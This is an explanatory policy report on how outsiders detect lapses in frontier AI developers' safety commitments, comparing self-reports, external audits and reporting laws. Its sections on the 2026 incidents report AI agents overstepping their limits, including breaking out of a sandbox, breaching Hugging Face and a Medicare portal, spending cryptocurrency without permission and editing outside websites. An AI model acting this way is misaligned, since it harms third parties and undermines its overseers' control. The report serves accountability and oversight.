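# Self-reports and external audits in monitoring frontier AI developers' safety commitments

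## What AI developers have promised, and what counts as a lapse

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023 they have made public promises about severe risks from their models, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The promises concern the computing power a company gives to safety work, the tests it runs on its models, and the safeguards it puts in place before releasing them. Most of what outsiders know about whether a company keeps its promises comes from the company itself.

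The two main ways for outsiders to find out more are to have the developer report on its own conduct at short intervals or to send in independent examiners from time to time. Nobody seems to have measured which method detects a broken promise sooner at AI companies, so any answer has to rest on known cases, calculation, and the experience of older industries that use both. The answer also depends on the promises, since neither method can detect a breach of a promise so vague that nobody can say what would break it.

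### Where the promises come from

The first set dates from July 21, 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the White House. They promised, among other things, to have their own staff and independent experts test AI systems before release, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), MIT Technology Review described the commitments as "voluntary and unenforceable". Brandie Nonnecke, who directs a policy lab at UC Berkeley, told the magazine that the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated". Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good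 on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

Companies also began to write safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a developer tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. Typically the developer names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and lists the safeguards it will add if tests show that a model has reached it. In May 2024, around an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in France. The agreement, which the policy archive AGORA keeps as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), includes a promise not to develop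 or deploy a model at all if the company cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

The White House returned to the subject in September 2026 with a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the signatories agreed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The accord is also voluntary, and its only mention of legislation is a remark that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". The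 Center for AI Safety, in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, judged that the four commitments went little further than the companies' earlier promises.

### Promises about computing power

To call a promise broken, an observer has to know the quantity promised, what it is a share of or which models it applies to, the deadline, and the exceptions. A pledge can sound exact without specifying most of these.

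In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a research team to work on the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to that problem. Compute is computing power, measured here as specialised chips and the hours they run. The 20% applies to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 5, 2023, but the announcement does not give that amount. The deadline is presumably July 2027. OpenAI listed no exceptions, but it pledged the compute to the problem rather than to the new team, and it expected "many teams to contribute". To check whether OpenAI kept the pledge, an observer would therefore need to know what other work the company counted, as well as how much compute the new team received.

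The team did not know how to read the pledge either. One person who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* said nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The confusion is understandable because compute can mean a fleet of chips or a budget to spend down. A fifth of the fleet for four years is 20% every year, while a fifth of the budget spread over four years is 5% a year.

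Suppose the work receives 1% of the base each year. On the 20% reading, the company is 19 percentage points short at the first anniversary. On the 5% reading it is 4 points short. On the back-loaded reading it is on schedule, and nobody can call a lapse until the fourth year runs out in 2027. The same spending is a breach in July 2024 or no breach for three more years, depending on a sentence that OpenAI never wrote. (Kahn's sources said that the team never got anything close to 20%.)

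Because the pledge is a share of the compute OpenAI had in 2023, it would also become a smaller share of the company's total as it added compute. If OpenAI's compute grew tenfold by the end of the period, the full 20% would equal 2% of its total at that point.

Other promises about compute set limits on training. On November 30, 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the early part of the training moves from November to January, and Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models. The waiting period is much easier to judge than a percentage.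 An observer needs to know when training ended and when research use began, and needs a rule for when a model counts as newly trained. But the company holds both dates, and an outsider could not tell if it had waited nine days instead of 14.

### Promises about safety testing

The Seoul signatories agreed to assess the risks of their models "before deploying that model or system, and, as appropriate, before and during training". The assessment before deployment has a firm deadline, because the date of a public release is known, but "as appropriate" lets the company decide whether a test during training is due. A company that ran no such tests could say that none were appropriate, and even an examiner with all of its documents could not prove otherwise from the wording.

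The quantity is harder to specify for tests than for compute. A developer can test a model for an afternoon or for two months, and testers can vary in how hard they try to draw out its full abilities. METR found a stated intention to elicit full capabilities in seven of the twelve frameworks. Where a framework lacks one, even a weak test counts as testing the model. Magic, a developer of coding models, committed to developing detailed evaluations of dangerous capabilities before deploying frontier coding models. Taken alone, that commitment sets a deadline for developing the evaluations but not for running them.

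Small changes in wording can change which models a promise covers. In July 2023 the White House commitments applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Wang and colleagues note that when eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Under the July wording, a company whose best model trails its rivals' could keep releasing improved models without having to test them until one overtook every rival's. Under the September wording, it has to test each new best model of its own. Neither version covers a cheaper model that is weaker than the company's best, even if far more people use it.

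### Promises about deployment

In version 2 of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes that it does "not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High when it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The help counts only if it goes beyond what the novice could do with the tools available in 2021.

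To identify a lapse, an observer needs the test results that place the model above or below the threshold, and a standard for judging the safeguards. The observer can compare the results with the threshold's definition, but the only standard for the safeguards is the word "sufficiently", and OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient. An outsider who thinks the safeguards are too weak disagrees with the company but has not proved a lapse.

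The definition of deployment also matters. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which regulates frontier developers, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except when this is mainly for evaluation or development. The definition excludes internal deployment, meaning a developer's own use of its models, though the developer's framework must still cover the risks of that use. OpenAI's framework has a higher threshold, Critical, at which the company requires safeguards during development regardless of its release plans. That duty begins with an internal test result, so no public release marks the date.

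Promises to publish a document are far easier to check. California requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day they deploy it. Anyone who can find the release date and the report can see whether the company was on time, though not whether the report is true.

### What makes a promise checkable

The seventh White House commitment, on research into the risks that AI poses to society, includes the words "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". It is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a company had broken this. Wang and colleagues had to split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions to score the companies, and one of the 30 is still whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams. They relied only on what the companies had published, so a zero on their scale means that they found no sufficient public document,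 and the company may have done the work without publishing it.

Vague wording and undisclosed facts are separate problems that need separate remedies. More reports or auditors will not help when a commitment is worded so loosely that no fact would settle whether it was kept. A report or an audit can help when the wording is clear but the facts are held inside the company. OpenAI's 20% pledge had both problems, while the Seoul promise to publish a framework by the French summit in February 2025 had neither. Six of the sixteen original Seoul signatories were missing from METR's list ten months after the deadline, and anyone can check the list against the companies' websites.

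Wang and colleagues advise governments to have each commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show completion. Rewritten this way, the 20% pledge might require that, in each year until July 2027, at least 5% of the chip-hours available per year as of July 5, 2023 be spent on projects from a published list, which an accountant could check. The advice has limits because publishing exactly how a company guards its model weights would help thieves, so some promises can be checked only by an examiner who keeps the details confidential.

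### Reports, audits and delay

A lapse is a period in which a developer does not keep a commitment, whether by error or by choice. A self-report is information about compliance that the developer compiles and sends to a government, an evaluator or the public. The reporting interval is the time between consecutive scheduled self-reports.

In an external audit, an independent party with access to non-public information examines compliance. The scoring by Wang and colleagues was independent, but it was not an external audit because they saw only public documents. A compliance review is an external audit that checks only whether a developer follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough, so a company with a weak framework can pass. The auditor in the 2026 Accord similarly assesses whether the company's controls and monitoring operate properly.

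Detection delay is the time from the start of a lapse until someone outside the responsible team learns of it. Suppose a developer misses a March 1 deadline for finishing a test. If it admits this in a quarterly report on March 31, the delay is 30 days. If the report omits it and an auditor finds it on September 1, the delay is 184 days. A false alarm is a warning of a lapse when there is none. Vague promises make false alarms more likely, because two honest people can read the same sentence and disagree about whether the company has broken it.

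### Errors, concealed breaches and rewritten promises

An error is a lapse that the developer does not know about. Engineers might update a released model without noticing that the change was large enough to require new tests. Even an honest self-report would then omit the lapse. In a concealed breach, people at the company know about the lapse but leave it out of the report or deny it. The two look the same from outside, but errors call for better internal checks, while concealment calls for a source of information that the company does not control.

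A developer that expects to miss a commitment can also change the text first, which avoids a lapse but removes the protection. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve" if they give reasons in public, and all twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for updates. By December 2025, Anthropic's framework had reached version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0. Many changes will be improvements, and rules need revision in a field where knowledge advances quickly. But if a company loosened a rule a week before it would have broken it, a compliance review against the current text would find nothing wrong. To detect this, a reviewer needs dated copies of every version and the dates of the company's decisions.

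### How a voluntary framework became binding

California's SB 53, which the governor approved on September 29, 2025, gave some of these promises legal force. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which are roughly risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

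Each company sets its own thresholds, and the state holds the company to them. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue. That maximum is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as "large". The duty to comply covers only the framework, so a pledge in a blog post, like OpenAI's 20%, or a signature on the Accord becomes binding in this way only if the company writes it into the framework. Because the framework is enforceable, a cautious company now has a reason to word it loosely.

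A developer can still lawfully rewrite its commitments, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of making a material change. For up to a month, outsiders may therefore be judging its conduct against a version it has already dropped.

The law also bans materially false or misleading claims about compliance with the framework, except those that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. It makes no such exception for failing to comply. A developer that accidentally skips a required test and sincerely reports that it ran every test may avoid liability for the false report but still be liable for skipping the test.

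## How past lapses came to light, and how long it took

OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute is one of the best-documented promises that an AI developer allegedly did not keep. The public heard of the shortfall almost a year later, from people who knew the team that was meant to receive the compute. Other cases came out when watchdog groups compared companies' documents with their products, when a hacked company noticed an attack, or when the developer reported them. The delays range from none to about eleven months and seem to depend mostly on who holds the evidence.

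Companies rarely publish when other teams learned of a lapse, so the delays below end when someone outside the company found out.

### The compute pledge

Kahn published his article on May 21, 2024, 321 days after OpenAI made the pledge. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Four days before the article was published, Jan Leike, who had resigned as the team's co-leader, posted that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

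OpenAI had the relevant figures much sooner, because it reassessed its compute budgets every quarter. If it had published the team's share each quarter, outsiders could have seen in autumn 2023 that it was low, though they would still have had to work out which reading of the pledge applied. Employees also had a reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back vested equity from people who criticised it, and some of Kahn's sources feared losing theirs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never enforced the clause and was changing the paperwork.

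Five sources said the shortage grew worse after the board's failed attempt to fire Altman in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start. If the lapse began in November, the delay would shorten to about six months.

A later New Yorker investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at around 1% to 2%. In October 2026, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that a "low double-digit percentage" of the company's total compute now went to improving alignment, meaning work to make models behave as intended (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). If that total had grown tenfold since July 2023, 12% of it would exceed all the compute OpenAI had then, so the company could still claim to meet the pledge by July 2027, provided this work counts. Outsiders cannot check the percentage or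 the total.

### Testing and releases

An allegation about testing also came from an insider. *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (2024), from the news site Transformer, recounts a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o, released in May 2024, through internal tests in one week. A whistleblower said that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. The Post's report appeared about two months after the release. The White House commitments set no minimum length for tests, so OpenAI may have tested badly without breaking them.

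A year after Meta and Microsoft signed the commitments, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that neither company appeared to test whether its models could copy themselves, which the commitments mention explicitly. Meta replied that it instead tests for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

Cases involving model releases tend to surface faster because the company has published much of the evidence. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compares new models with their developers' frameworks. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several of the group's cases.

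On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to evaluate a model again when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run additional evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which describes the model and its tests. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model during that week. This is plausible but unproven, since longer reasoning alone can raise a score. If Google did run the additional evaluations, it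 may also have kept its promise as worded, but outsiders cannot confirm that unpublished tests took place.

In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend. The evidence of a lapse was in OpenAI's own safety report. OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it conceded that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that can also work alone for long periods, an ability it says it has no robust way to evaluate. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear.

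xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework in February 2025, when the Seoul commitment fell due, but the draft consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, six months late. In it xAI promised not to deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks on their own.

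### Scorecards and rewritten promises

Other outsiders have tried to score compliance across the industry. Wang and colleagues examined sixteen companies' public documents up to December 31, 2024, about 17 months after the first companies signed the White House commitments. Two scorers independently judged all 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Vague wording in the commitments was a main cause of the disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13.3%.

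Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen got zero. The paper gives the average score in this area as 17% in its abstract but 22.9% in its results. The higher figure cannot be right, because none of the other five companies met all three criteria, which limits the average to 20.8%.

OpenAI ranked first despite its record on compute because of how the companies were scored. Wang and colleagues did not count press reports such as Kahn's, and they credited a company for a constructive step even if it also did something contradictory. They gave companies that made no audio or image models full marks for watermarking. A high score therefore mostly reflects how much a company has published about its efforts.

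The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. No company got better than a C+ in the 2026 edition, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments.

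Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a promise to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 without that promise. Outsiders could read the new text at once, so there was no delay in detecting the change, but a failure to pause no longer counts as a lapse.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the change. He said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the opposite finding could force a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. If he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can make a company's reports about its own tests less reliable. Gallagher answers that a company should not be able to weaken a commitment when it becomes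 inconvenient. She adds that Anthropic had already written a separate, much thinner document to satisfy California's law, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. She thinks an auditor would probably find the company in compliance with it. Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic voluntarily delayed a training run.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 several developers admitted that their AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) had entered computer systems without permission. These incidents count as lapses only where a commitment covered them. Sometimes the commitment covers how an incident is reported, not the incident itself. OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident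 and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

The quickest detection came from a victim, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents attacked it on July 11–13, and it disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible on July 20, four days after this public disclosure, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

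The best-documented timeline concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal early on June 19, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, and the company emailed the Australian agency on September 10. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, 54 passed before the first known record inside OpenAI and 29 after it. (The usual count of 84, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, starts from June 18, the US date.) A duty to report promptly could have shortened only the last 29 days. If the breach was serious enough to fall under the EU code, which is far from certain, OpenAI's five-day reporting deadline passed by August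 17.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first and that it "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". The email then went unread in a public inbox for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach on September 19. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach only because it had begun to review old training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. The self-report thus depended on a victim's earlier discovery.

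On September 16 OpenAI began regular public disclosures with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six cases. The Medicare breach was not among them, which Tom's Hardware attributes to the framework's slower track for cases that affect third parties. In one of the six, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it. This case dates from October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. It appears to be one that OpenAI discovered on May 25, 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to notice it and almost four more to disclose it.

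By mid-October the page listed 19 incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of them happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. For example, a model spent cryptocurrency without permission on June 26, which OpenAI discovered in September and disclosed in October. OpenAI disclosed an October 6 incident within ten days. It had by then extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluation runs, which may explain the faster disclosure.

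In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that OpenAI officials knew and had chosen not to disclose it. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* reports the company's response that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Within days, independent researchers had traced the agents to more websites, as Fortune (2026) reported. The agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, and had left traces in a public log at Vanderbilt University.

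Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached outside organisations during evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A similar incident happened at Google in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. That Ukrainian news item, from about late September, is a weak source for the date.

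### Who found each case

The first table contains alleged lapses, and the second contains incidents that may or may not have broken a commitment.

| Commitment | Start | Known outside | Delay | Found by | Dispute or company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of compute | July 5, 2023 | May 21, 2024 | 321 days | Employees, through a journalist | Yearly share unclear; no comment |
| Meta and Microsoft: tests for self-replication | July 2023 at the earliest | July 2024 | Up to 12 months | Outside researcher | Meta tests a related ability |
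| OpenAI: testing of GPT-4o | May 2024 | By July 2024 | About 2 months | Employee, through a journalist | Promise set no minimum length |
| xAI: framework by February 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 | None | Watchdog group | A draft appeared on time |
| xAI: limit on lying | August 2025 | Not dated | Unknown | Watchdog group | xAI: limit did not cover coding models |
| OpenAI: safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Not dated | Unknown | Outside researchers | OpenAI: wording was ambiguous |
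| Google: new evaluations for Deep Think | February 12, 2026 | About February 19, 2026 | About 7 days | Watchdog group | Google: ran additional evaluations |

| Incident | Start | Known outside | Delay | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: file upload | October 2025 | September 16, 2026 | About 11 months | Self-report |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Spring 2026 | Early September 2026 | About 3–6 months | Journalist |
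| Anthropic: evaluations | April 2026 | July 30, 2026 | 3–4 months | Self-report |
| Google: security test | May 2026 | By late September 2026 | Under 5 months | Unclear |
| OpenAI: chemistry wiki | May 2026 | By September 9, 2026 | About 4 months | Outside researchers |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | June 18, 2026 | September 10, 2026 | 84 days (83 in a single time zone) | Self-report |
| OpenAI: cryptocurrency wallet | June 26, 2026 | Mid-October 2026 | About 110 days | Self-report |
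| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | By July 16, 2026 | At most 5 days | Victim |
| OpenAI: October incident | October 6, 2026 | By October 16, 2026 | At most 10 days | Self-report |

Outside researchers and watchdog groups found six of the sixteen cases, and developers reported five themselves. Employees exposed two through journalists, Reuters uncovered one, and a victim noticed one. It is unclear who first reported the Google case. These totals depend on how the cases are grouped. Counting all 19 incidents on OpenAI's page separately would put self-reports well ahead.

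No external audit found any of these lapses, but hardly anyone was auditing. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that external assessments of compliance were still limited. METR's investigation at OpenAI, for instance, came after the Hugging Face attack was public. The lack of audit findings is therefore weak evidence of what regular audits would catch.

All five self-reports concern incidents, and none of the seven alleged lapses came to light through a company's admission. Seven cases are too few to conclude that developers never admit to breaking a promise. But Google, xAI and OpenAI (over GPT-5.3-Codex) each maintained that they had followed their rules or that the rule did not apply. A company that believes this has no lapse to report, so asking it to report monthly instead of yearly would not change its answer. Outsiders caught these cases because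 they could check the companies' promises against publicly available facts.

How accessible the evidence was seems to explain the delays better than who found it. Lapses usually came to light within days when the facts were public or a victim could see them, but took months when the evidence was in OpenAI's budgets or in logs that nobody had reviewed. The chemistry wiki is an exception, because the edits were public for months before anyone connected them with OpenAI.

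### Lapses that nobody found

The tables contain only cases that somebody discovered. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. Information Age reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. Reuters reports that California's attorney general, who sued the company in November, counts 80 known incidents.

More lapses will probably emerge, at least from OpenAI. The company told the Australian inquiry that it was reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. Developers that search less thoroughly will report fewer incidents even if their models behave no better, so the long list of OpenAI cases is poor evidence that OpenAI is the worst offender.

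The recorded delays are also probably too short. An incident from October 2026 can appear in a table compiled that December only if somebody found it within about two months, and any incident that stays hidden until 2028 is missing altogether.

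## The reporting schedules now in use

Governments and developers have begun to set deadlines for reporting on safety to outsiders. Some reports are due on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, and others only after an event, such as a cyberattack or the release of a model.

An outsider can learn more from the absence of a quarterly report than from the absence of an incident report. If a quarterly report does not arrive, the recipient knows that the company has missed a deadline. The absence of an incident report may mean that there was no incident, that the company overlooked one, or that it decided an incident did not qualify. Missing release reports are easier to notice, because anyone can see that a model has come out and look for its report.

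Deadlines for incident reports also tend to run from the day the company discovers the incident. A 15-day deadline counted from the first known record of the Medicare breach inside OpenAI would have made the company's email about it 14 days earlier, and a 48-hour deadline would have made it 27 days earlier.

### California's quarterly summaries

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses both kinds of report. For the scheduled kind, large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. The law does not define "reasonable" or require the office to approve the schedule, so a developer could try to report once a year.

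The law also sets no minimum number of assessments. If a developer's framework calls for an assessment only when a new model is ready, a quarter could pass with nothing to summarise.

Developers file the summaries through a confidential portal, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains. Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments to the bill removed assessments of internal models from its public disclosure requirements.

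The office must review developers' incident reports, but the law does not require it to review the summaries, and it is unclear whether anyone will. The law also allows the office and the Attorney General to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, the Legislature and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. A developer could therefore file all four summaries on time each year without anyone reading them closely. Frequent summaries help only if someone compares each summary with the last and with the company's framework.

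The law also sets two reporting intervals inside the company. Large developers must give employees who manage serious risks an anonymous way to report dangers or violations. The employee gets a monthly update on the investigation, and officers and directors, except any the employee has accused, see the disclosures at least once a quarter. This could bring an error to senior management's attention sooner, but it does not alert the state unless someone also reports the error there.

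### California's incident reports

All frontier developers, including those below the revenue threshold, must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm: death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count. According to the Assembly's analysis, the requirement of actual harm in some categories was a late amendment.

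In *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. It says the law covers only incidents with deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Both reasons overlook the details of the law's deception category, which requires no injury and excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was measuring hacking ability, so the attack might have qualified if the models had deceived OpenAI's monitoring. But the models got out by exploiting an unknown software flaw, which is not obviously deception, so OpenAI would have had a defensible reason not to file.

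Outsiders will see little of what developers file. Starting on January 1, 2027, the office must produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed. The report must combine the incidents and leave out names, which would prevent readers from matching an incident to a company or a broken commitment. An incident that reaches the office just after one report would not appear until the next, about a year later. The Attorney General must produce a similar yearly report on employees' disclosures.

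### How California's system is working

Before the law took effect, a Stanford group that tracks transparency in AI studied 13 companies and found that only three regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters (2025).

Eleven months later, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the law "a critical first step". They describe a system in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify the claims. They think California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also list basic choices the state faces as implementation begins, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents. This suggests that verification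 is well behind reporting. Some contributors to the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services itself.

An expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom also wants faster reports. Its recommendations, released on November 18, would cut the 15-day window to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel would also expand incident reporting, which may matter more, since a shorter deadline does nothing for incidents outside the definition of a reportable incident. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.

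These are proposals for a legislature that was due to return on December 7. According to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

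### New York, the European Union and the G7

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law on frontier developers with those passed by New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state after determining that one has occurred. Illinois adds a yearly audit.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a more detailed schedule. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. By the time a signatory puts a model on the European market, it must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards. If it sends an interim report first, it can take up to 15 more business days to send the full one. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model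 has not changed. It must also reassess its framework every 12 months.

The code's deadlines for serious incidents depend on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The reporting period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. In the Hugging Face case this was around July 20, nine days after the attack began. After the first report, the company must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Once a company has reported an incident, the regulator can therefore tell if it stops sending updates.

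The AI Office receives the full documents, while the public gets summaries at most. The office can check a report by demanding further information and evaluating models itself, but it receives no report when a company fails to recognise an incident.

The G7's Hiroshima process has a much lighter reporting framework, which the OECD runs. Companies volunteer to answer a questionnaire about how they manage risks and to update their answers every year. The OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. Readers can compare a company's descriptions of its testing from year to year, but a general description seldom shows whether the company ran a particular test on a particular model.

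### The American plan for quarterly reports on compute

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report every quarter on large training runs and computing clusters. The requirement would have applied to companies that had carried out such work or planned to do so within six months.

The threshold for a training run was 10^26 operations, the figure that California later used to define a frontier model. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second, along with very fast connections between the machines. At 10^20 operations per second, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. A quarterly report could therefore have arrived long after a run had finished, which is presumably one reason the department also asked for plans.

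The reports would have covered physical and digital security, control of the model weights, and the results of safety tests. Companies would have sent them to the department in confidence, and officials could have asked follow-up questions. For seven quarters after reporting, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that each quarter, so it could not have hidden a training run during that time without making a false statement or missing a deadline.

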